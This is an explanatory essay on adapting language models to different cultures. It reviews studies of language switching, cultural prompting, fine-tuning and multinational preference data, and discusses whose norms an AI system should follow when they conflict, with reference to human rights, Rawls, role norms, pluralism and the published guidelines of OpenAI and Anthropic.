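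Models judge replies more reliably when researchers tell them what to look for. In the taarof study, GPT-4 received the expected response with each scene and agreed with human markers on 94% of 50 replies. The politeness classifier did not receive the expected responses, and it approved most of the replies that Iranians would have found wrong. A model that marks replies well when given the norm may therefore mark them poorly when it has to supply the norm itself.

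## Can a language model be adapted to a culture?

In the taarof study, GPT-4 graded replies accurately when given the expected response, so supplying the right information should correct some of a model's cultural mistakes. The cheapest ways to do this are to prompt the model in another language or name a culture in its instructions. Developers can also train the model further on cultural examples, or pay people in many countries to compare its answers. Or the assistant can ask the user for the information, which costs developers little but takes the user's time.

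### Writing in another language

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether models answer differently in Chinese and English. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, they ran each psychological test 100 times in each language on GPT-4 and on ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In one test, the models showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues by choosing between pairs of circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. In Chinese, both models chose more overlap, and they also attributed people's behaviour more to circumstances and less to personality.

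The language affected business advice too. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT was asked to help an insurance company choose a slogan, and it favoured one about the customer's own peace of mind in English and one about the family's future in Chinese. If emails follow the same pattern, an engineer who asked for help in Chinese would get a draft that did more to protect her manager's standing.

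Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that the effect is general. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, using 30 to 60 items in each main experiment, whereas some of the original tests had only four. Averaged over the models, the prompt's language made almost no difference, though GPT was still sensitive to it in two tasks and ERNIE in one. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined their reply because it judged that the reply did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

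Sun and Wang's experiments differed from those of Lu and colleagues. They wrote their own test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they made the models give reasons for each answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of language. Together, the two studies are evidence that language affects the answers of particular models on particular tasks, but the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

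*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compares GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in scenarios that include facework, the ways people protect their own and each other's public image. The Western models stressed individualism and directness, while the Chinese models used more collectivist and high-context strategies. GPT-4 changed its style when the prompt was in Chinese.

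However, a developer's home country is an unreliable guide to its model's style. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 with the American model GPT-4o and found several of the expected differences reversed. GPT-4o scored higher on some measures of attention to context and relationships, which psychologists associate with East Asia. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Chinese and American models prompted in their own languages were close to their home countries' values overall. But DeepSeek scored highest of all the models on indulgence, while Hofstede gives China a low score.

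*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the effect of language from that of a stated country. Three models answered prompts written in English or in a user's native language, with or without the user's country named. Naming the country moved all three towards collectivist answers, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. The language mattered less, and its effect depended on the model. When the country was named, switching to the native language moved Claude further towards collectivism, while Gemini seemed to treat the switch as a sign that the user valued autonomy. Switching languages could therefore make the engineer's draft more deferential with one assistant and less so with another.

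An engineer who switches to Chinese for its office manners may also get changes she did not want, such as different answers about politics. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), when asked in English how to take blessings from elders before an important task, DeepSeek-R1 described the customs of several cultures. When asked in Chinese, it described only Chinese customs. It also took a Chinese perspective on general questions, such as which country will win the AI race. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

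### Naming the culture

Cultural prompting makes the choice of culture explicit. In an early and detailed test, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) described individual people to the models as well as naming a country. They built 303 Egyptian profiles from the World Values Survey and matched each to an American one with the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 survey questions as each person, in English and in Arabic, and the researchers compared the responses with that person's actual survey answers.

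The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for answers close to the right one. The researchers left out questions that the matched Egyptian and American answered the same way.

| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 50 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
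| AceGPT-Chat | 46 | 49 | 55 | 51 |
| mT0-XXL | 45 | 47 | 53 | 58 |

Arabic prompts raised GPT-3.5's score for Egyptians by 3 points, but it was still 16 points below the model's score for Americans in English. LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained mostly on English text, did worse in Arabic, so prompting in a language helps only if the model has had enough training in it. AceGPT, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat with further training in Arabic and English, scored 5 points higher than the original for Egyptians in Arabic and 9 points lower for Americans in English.

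AlKhamissi and colleagues also proposed anthropological prompting, in which they instruct the model to reason like an ethnographer after long fieldwork. The prompt includes explanations of how insiders and outsiders see a practice differently and how personal experience shapes people's views. They report that this improved cultural alignment.

Plain cultural prompting has had mixed results. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which placed OpenAI's models on the cultural map, prompting brought GPT-4 and later models closer to 71–81% of countries. Khan and colleagues, however, found that models' prompted answers differed more from a country's answers than other countries' answers did. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompting brought seven of eight models closer to the six target countries, but Japan and China remained difficult to match.

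How a prompt uses a culture may matter as much as which culture it names. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models were better at estimating what percentage of a group would choose each answer than at reproducing those percentages by answering one at a time. The engineer might therefore ask the model "What share of senior managers in Korean engineering firms would object to this wording?" before asking for a draft. Telling the model to write as a Korean would skip that estimate and hide how much Korean managers disagree.

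### Stereotypes and lost variety

A prompt that names a culture can make a model exaggerate what is typical there. Durmus and colleagues found this when they asked a model how a Russian would answer. This matters most for people who don't share the typical view, such as a manager who prefers a plain correction in a country where most managers prefer a hint.

Adding personal details to a prompt does not necessarily restore the variety of human answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models to answer as 63 personas, rating the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Each persona combined a country, a sex, an age group and a level of education, and each model answered 100 times per persona. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of survey respondents chose 10 and the rest spread across the scale. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, chose 5 in 90% of its answers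 for this group. Google's Gemma 3 12B mostly chose 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country.

Even a model that used such details perfectly could not predict individuals well. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Hu and Collier in which characteristics like age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. For example, the engineer's manager may be a 58-year-old Japanese graduate and still have asked his team for blunt corrections.

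### Training on survey answers

Developers can adapt a model to a culture by fine-tuning it. *CultureLLM* (2024) starts with World Values Survey questions and the answers people in a culture gave. A model rewords each question while the answer stays the same, which turns a small survey sample into a larger training set. The researchers then fine-tune a separate model for each culture, such as Arabic or Turkish. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, these models were better at practical tasks such as detecting offensive language.

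Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether such training harms other groups. They chose the five personas that Bielik represented worst, all American, and trained the model on 1,180 of their answers to questions about subjects such as politics, economics and family. They left out every question about religion, then tested the model again on the importance of God. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

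The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, so a negative change in the table is an improvement.

| Personas | Number | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Americans in the training data | 5 | −16.8% |
| Other Americans | 12 | +6.3% |
| Slovaks | 23 | −10.4% |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% |

The five worst-represented personas were all American before the training and all Chinese, aged 50 or over, afterwards. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251%.

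The overall average almost concealed this. Among the 58 personas outside the training data, the average distance rose by 0.077 for the 23 Chinese, fell by 0.032 for the 23 Slovaks and rose by 0.008 for the 12 other Americans. Across all 58 it rose by about 0.02, which was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that figure could have released the model.

Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement on an untrained question as a sign that the model learned how Americans of these kinds answer surveys in general. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the training made the model rate God's importance higher for everyone, even though the prompts named each persona's country. This brought its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, and further from those of the Chinese, most of whom are not.

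The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. Training on Chinese personas increased its distance from them by 13.9% on average, and the model attributed more religious belief to them than before. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than Bielik and started further from the human answers, and the results don't show which of these differences mattered. All the results rest on a single survey question.

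Another weakness of the training data was that the researchers treated each group's most common answer to a question as the correct one. If 40% of a group chose 10 and the rest chose other numbers, the data included only 10. This training can make a model's answers more like those of the intended country while also teaching it that everyone there agrees.

In the engineer's case, developers who make the assistant more deferential for users in her country could unintentionally do the same for users in Denmark. Separate adaptations would avoid this. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, for which Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik trained eleven sets of added parameters on one model, each for a different group, and let users choose between them. Someone still has to choose the right set for each conversation, so this choice has the same weaknesses as a context label.

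### From survey answers to conduct

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) examined whether training a model on survey data changes its behaviour in other tasks. It concluded that World Values Survey data give insight into values but too little context to guide behaviour. A model could learn that people in the engineer's country respect authority and still lack the context to advise her on whether to copy in the team. The data for distinct cultures also overlapped considerably, so training on them may blur differences that matter in practice.

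Training on judgments about concrete behaviour may work better. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study by Jinnai in which a model trained on English data reflecting Japanese moral norms did better on cross-cultural alignment than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms, so the content of the examples mattered more than their language. Language also had an effect in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where fine-tuning Llama 2 in different languages changed its answers to cultural questions.

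*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used model-written examples instead of survey answers. The researchers began with about 30,000 prompts from an existing collection and had a model sort them into UNESCO's categories of culture. A second model wrote more questions for categories with too few. GPT-4.1 then answered each question, and another model checked whether its answers were helpful, harmless and honest. If every answer to a question failed, GPT-4.1 tried again with feedback up to two times, and the researchers discarded the question if those attempts also failed. This left 1,500 examples in English.

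Kashyap and colleagues report that culturally fine-tuned models scored 4% to 6% higher on a combined measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had 18% fewer cultural failures. Models wrote, filtered and scored the answers, so a mistaken idea about a custom could have passed every stage. The examples also cover little of what the engineer needs. Two categories for festivals and markets make up just over half of them, followed by theatre, crafts and food, and none of the 30 categories is about rank or work.

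One of their examples shows another limitation. The culturally grounded answer to whether alcohol should be served at all family gatherings is that practices vary and that a respectful approach considers people's preferences. This is true and avoids imposing one culture's norm, but a similar answer would not help the engineer decide what to write in her email.

*The Culture Funnel* (2026) traces how much cultural material the training data contains at each stage and reports that adding cultural information improved benchmark results. Adding this information could help with the loss of variety if each example showed where a judgment came from and who disagreed with it. The researchers training Bielik left out these details.

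### Preferences from many countries

Preference data record what people choose when they see actual answers, so they are closer to conduct than survey data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 English-speaking people in many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Each rating links to a profile of the participant, so researchers can see whether people who prefer blunt answers differ from others in traits such as age or background. This reveals some of the context behind a rating, but only what the profile records.

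Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, identified a different problem: people can choose only from the answers they see. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, people's choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

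To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants read everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel suggestions, and chose between four answers, three of them handpicked to differ in values (for example, one traditional, one secular and one balanced). Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expression side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

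Developers usually generate several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Suppose a model writes a frank email for the engineer 95% of the time and a deferential one 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of four drafts is deferential is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, an annotator who wants a deferential draft has to choose among four frank ones. She may pick the shortest, and the data will show a preference for brevity.

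Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real answers. On average, sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When they instead told a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The instruction didn't mention tradition, so the models could produce such answers but seldom did by default. In the engineer's case, the same method would show each annotator a frank email, a private note and a hint.

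They then trained models to prefer particular values, using the PRISM prompts with different sets of answers. Models trained on the original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed the target value more strongly than the untrained model about half the time, as expected by chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers from one model did so in about 70–90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn from varied answers, but not how well they would learn a real community's preferences.

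The researchers used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset from paid annotators in the same five countries.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

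Because several people answered the same prompt, developers can see how divided a country is over one request. The larger number of conversations per person also lets them learn individual preferences without relying on nationality. But a model wrote the varied answers, so any form of politeness it didn't produce would be missing. The data also covers only five countries, which leaves out most of the world, including Korea and Japan.

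### Asking the user

The assistant can't learn from any of these methods that this particular manager once thanked the engineer for a frank correction, but the engineer could tell it if it asked. Zhang and colleagues quote one PRISM participant who complained that a conversation "was missing asking me questions". One complaint doesn't show how many other users want questions, or whether their replies would lead to better answers.

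The earlier scores for a blunt and a soft draft can also show when asking the engineer a question would help. Suppose again that 60% of readers like plain speech, so there is a 60% chance that the manager does. If he does, a blunt draft is worth 1. If he does not, a blunt draft is worth 0 and a soft draft is worth 1. The table varies how well the soft draft suits a manager who likes plain speech and how reliably the engineer can say what he prefers. It assumes that the assistant follows her answer.

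| Value of the soft draft to a plain-spoken manager | Best result without asking | Asking, her answer always right | Asking, her answer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

The assistant should ask when no single draft is safe. If a plain-spoken manager would probably miss the error in a soft draft, asking helps a good deal, even if the engineer's answer is sometimes wrong. Asking adds little when the soft draft suits almost everyone, and acting on an unreliable answer is then worse than not asking.

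The assistant's questions also matter. If it asks where she comes from, her answer may set off the large shift towards collectivism that *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* measured when a prompt named a country. The paper calls this a form of sycophancy, because the model responds to who the user claims to be and ignores how she communicates. Asking how the manager has reacted to corrections before would give the assistant more relevant information and less reason to rely on a stereotype.

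The assistant could also infer the answer from what she has already written. If she mentions that the manager "hates surprises", the assistant could suggest a private note without asking. The language she writes in is a weaker clue, especially if it is English.

A new employee may not know what her manager expects. The assistant could then write a frank draft and a deferential one and explain what kind of manager each would suit, so that she could show both to a colleague who knows him.

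## Whose norms should an AI system follow when they conflict?

An assistant could know every relevant norm and still have to choose between them. Suppose the engineer comes from a community where colleagues correct one another openly, and her manager comes from one where people raise mistakes in private. She asks the assistant for the draft, but her manager has to read it.

Conflicts also arise within a community. For example, a 24-year-old woman who lives where unmarried daughters stay with their parents might think the norm is wrong and want help telling her parents she is moving out.

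The hardest conflicts affect someone outside the conversation. For example, a father might ask an AI system to write a letter withdrawing his 15-year-old daughter from school so that she can marry, as most girls in his district do at that age.

### The user's community

The best reason to follow the norms of the user's community is that the user has to live there. If an assistant writes a defiant letter for the woman who is moving out, she, not the assistant, will have to face her relatives. A company also has no obvious right to change how families on another continent live. Normative relativists would go further and call any such interference wrong.

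The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas made a liberal version of this argument in 1992. He held that a state should let cultural communities run their own affairs, even in illiberal ways, as long as members are free to leave. An assistant that took this view could respect the norm about unmarried daughters and still help a daughter move out.

Susan Moller Okin doubted that this protects the people who most need protection. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she argued that older men often speak for a community, and that its norms may restrict women and girls most at home, where outsiders seldom look. The freedom to leave does little for a girl with no money or schooling, and the father's letter would take his daughter out of school.

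Following the community's norms also doesn't settle the disagreement between the engineer and her manager, who belong to different communities. Even within one community, the assistant has to decide whose opinion counts, since most young women there may agree with the one who wants to move out.

### The individual user

Following the user's norms avoids that problem. It serves both the woman who rejects her community's norm and her sister who accepts it, as long as each says what she wants, whereas following the community's norms serves only the sister. Since most of the variation in people's values lies within countries, there are probably many users like the woman who rejects the norm.

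Critics can reply that putting the individual first is itself a cultural norm. An assistant that tells the woman "it's your life" has taken a side in her argument with her parents. This is a fair objection to the wording but a weaker one to the policy, because an assistant can help her without praising independence. It could just as readily help her sister explain to friends why she is staying.

The engineer wants the figures corrected and a good relationship with her manager. The assistant can adopt those aims and treat her manager's norms as information about how he will read the message. If she still wants to be blunt after learning how he will read it, the assistant can write the blunt version. If both of them had asked the assistant to settle a dispute, it would need a different rule, because it would have two users.

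The father's case shows the limit of this position. He is the user, and he has said what he wants. The usual amendment, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that people may do as they like unless they harm others. But the father may sincerely believe that an early marriage protects his daughter, so the assistant needs some account of harm that doesn't depend on his opinion.

### Universal limits

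Human rights are the most widely recognised candidate for settling such conflicts. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Article 16 requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, and Article 26 gives everyone a right to education. An assistant that followed these articles would refuse to write the father's letter, whatever his neighbours thought.

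In 1947, the American Anthropological Association objected that the draft Universal Declaration of Human Rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. But the drafters included P. C. Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, who is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in Article 1. Nearly every state has since joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, though some with reservations. This history weakens the charge that the rights are merely Western, but does not show that people everywhere would interpret them alike.

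In practice, rights also settle few everyday conflicts. No right determines how the engineer should word her message. Suppose a man wants help writing a letter to persuade his sister to give up her share of the family land, as sisters in his community customarily do. Article 17 protects her property, but she is free to give it away. Whether the letter respects her right depends on how much pressure she is under, which the assistant cannot see.

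Article 29 of the Declaration also allows the law to limit most rights for purposes such as protecting other people's rights, public order and the general welfare. Someone therefore has to judge whether a particular limit is justified.

### When models accept limits on rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested how models make such judgments. They covered 24 articles of the Declaration, including freedom from slavery and the right to take part in cultural life. For each article, GPT-4.1 wrote six scenarios in which a government restricts the right, combining a minor or severe restriction with normal times, civil unrest or a natural disaster. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate these 144 scenarios into seven other languages, bringing the total to 1,152.

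Eleven models responded to each scenario in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejects the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorses it). All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights, such as a fair trial. They also accepted severe restrictions most readily after a natural disaster, less readily during civil unrest, and least readily in normal times.

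The models' answers also depended on the language. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The researchers checked the pattern with new scenarios based on 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The table shows average scores for those scenarios.

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
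| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all 11 models | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

Some of the difference may come from the translations. In one scenario, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power", meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses a word for political power or authority, which could make strict government measures seem more reasonable. The researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English, but this would tend to miss the mistake, because the Chinese word also translates as "power".

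Instructions had a larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average gap between the two was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without any instruction and close to 5 as a defender of government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. For most of these models, a single sentence from a developer could largely remove the limits that human rights are supposed to provide.

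High scores don't always mean that a model disregards human rights. One scenario about freedom from slavery describes three months of compulsory community service with a stipend, housing and exemptions for hardship, which many people who oppose slavery would accept. Four graduate students who rated 20 of the scenarios averaged 2.86, with individual averages from 2.10 to 3.60. No model differed significantly from the students when giving only a number, but nine did when writing paragraphs, and eight of those were more accepting of the restrictions. The comparison is rough because there were only four raters.

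The models date from 2025 or earlier, and "the government" is always the one restricting the right. The study is therefore evidence about state power, but not about how a model would respond to the father, whose authority comes from custom.

### Agreement for different reasons

People may accept the same limit without sharing a reason for it. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and set it out most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies could support one set of political principles, each from within their own outlook. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should decide for themselves.

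Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, which he called a *modus vivendi*. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither side could win, and either would have stopped once it could win. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep to the shared principles even if it became stronger.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. He opposed trying to discover the true morality and build it into AI, since people would still disagree about it and some would have to live under rules they reject. He suggested human rights as a possible basis, because writers in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions have each found their own grounds for them.

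Gabriel considered two other ways to find fair principles. In one, people choose principles from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be the 15-year-old would have a strong reason to reject a rule that let fathers decide. In the other, people vote or otherwise combine their views, which raises the same aggregation problems as pooling preferences.

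The main weakness of overlapping consensus is that people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. A father may accept that marriage needs free consent and believe that a daughter who obeys him has given it. Rawls also limited the consensus to "reasonable" views, and someone has to decide which views qualify. For relations between countries, he proposed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) a much shorter list of human rights than the one in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His list includes freedom from slavery but not equal political rights. A consensus that includes more societies may therefore protect fewer rights.

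People may find it easier to agree on a particular case than on how to rank their values. A private note with the correct figures might satisfy the engineer because it is plain and her manager because nobody else sees it, even if they disagree about whether accuracy or reputation matters more. The note would not help if the team needed the figures at once.

### The norms of a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that matching people's preferences is the wrong goal, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and developers have no neutral way to add up the preferences of people who disagree. The paper proposes that each AI system be aligned with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system's behavior negotiate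 and agree on those standards.

People already rely on roles in this way. A court interpreter has to translate both sides faithfully but doesn't have to share the values of either. A lawyer acts for one client but isn't allowed to help that client commit a crime.

This explains why the answer in the engineer's case depends on the setting. As her writing assistant, the system should serve her aims and warn her how the manager may react. As an interpreter on a call between them, it should not soften her words unless both know it is doing so. As an adviser to the woman who is moving out, it should tell her what she may lose by moving and then help her with what she decides. In the father's case, the system's standards would have to include duties to people outside the conversation, such as his daughter, who has an obvious stake.

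However, cultures also disagree about what a role requires. In 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 older people in Los Angeles whether doctors should tell a patient about a diagnosis of cancer that has spread. About 87% of European Americans said yes, compared with 47% of Korean Americans. The instruction "act as a good doctor would" therefore means different things in the two groups. The role of a general-purpose assistant is also only a few years old, so it has few settled norms. No one has organised a negotiation that includes everyone the assistants affect, and for now the companies that build them set the standards.

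### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model could reflect differing values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

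| Kind | The engineer and her manager | The woman moving out | The father's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Shows her a frank draft and a private note | Explains several views, although she has already decided | Depends on whether early marriage counts as a reasonable view |
| Steerable | Writes in whichever style she picks | Helps, if she does the steering | Writes the letter, unless another rule forbids it |
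| Distributional | Can estimate how people like the manager would react | Helps some women and refuses others | Reproduces the district's majority view most of the time |

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting what people will think but a poor way to decide whom to help. If 30% of the woman's community thought that unmarried women could live alone, a model that matched the community's split of opinion would support about three in ten of the women who asked, chosen at random.

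Steerable pluralism suits the woman best, but only if she sets the perspective herself. If the developer has steered the model towards her community's values, its answers will contradict her. Overton pluralism suits a user who hasn't made up her mind, or who doesn't know what her manager expects.

None of the three settles the father's case. Someone still has to define the reasonable range for an Overton-pluralistic model and decide which perspectives a steerable one will refuse to adopt. Developers have to base those decisions on something else, such as human rights or the duties of a role.

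### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation. Below them come "system" rules, which only OpenAI can change, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally "guidelines", which a model may set aside because of clues in the context. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 about teenagers and other matters, but mention no change to the treatment of local norms or laws.

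Local norms can influence a good deal at the lowest level, that of guidelines. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes locally relevant AI as "reflecting cultural norms and values". But in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI does not let localisation override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. Under one higher-level rule, the assistant should explain relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side. A version of ChatGPT for a country where most people oppose euthanasia should therefore not adopt their view by default, although a user can ask for an argument on either side.

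The same rule has an exception for fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. In contrast, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why people value these councils and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI describes calling for modern courts to replace them as "judgmental". Marriage at 15 falls somewhere between these cases, so the model has to judge whether it is closer to slavery or the jirga.

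Law receives more weight than custom. OpenAI tells its models to obey applicable local law unless this conflicts with a short set of fundamental commitments, including opposition to persecution and mass surveillance. If a law requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. A rule about law is easier to apply than one about custom, because laws are written down. But an unelected government's laws may reflect people's beliefs less accurately than their customs do.

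The engineer's case depends on several rules. The assistant should follow her instructions, and if she pastes in an email from her manager, it should treat his words as information, not as instructions. It should also apply the same standards to everyone and ignore irrelevant demographic details. OpenAI illustrates this with two identical mathematical proofs by students called Mike and Maria, which should get the same mark. Nationality is clearly irrelevant to a proof, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is relevant to how deferential an email should be.

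The examples also contain norms. When a user asks whether she should break up with someone, the model answer in the OpenAI document begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". That claim is contested in communities where families choose partners together. The answer would encourage the woman who is moving out but might puzzle her sister.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic leaves more of these choices to the model, since its constitution for Claude relies more on explained reasons than on rules. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage relevant to conflicts between cultures, in which Anthropic hopes that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognise Claude's conduct as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". Anthropic cares less about Claude's moral theories than about its ability to act well in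 a particular situation, and it expects that Claude, like most people, can do so without first resolving the philosophical questions.

This resembles an overlapping consensus about conduct, since people may approve of the same reply for different reasons. It suits the engineer's case, where a tactful and accurate draft could satisfy people from both communities. It also suits the case of the man who wants his sister's land, because a model that exercises judgment can ask what she wants before writing anything.

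The aim gives less guidance when no reply would satisfy both sides. The father's neighbours may not consider Claude sensible or culturally savvy if it refuses to write his letter, and many people elsewhere would say the same if it agreed. Judging by what "many" people think doesn't determine which group should prevail. A user who disagreed with ChatGPT's answer could look for the rule behind it in the Model Spec. If she disagreed with Claude's, she could compare it with Anthropic's stated reasons, but two careful readers of those reasons might expect different replies.
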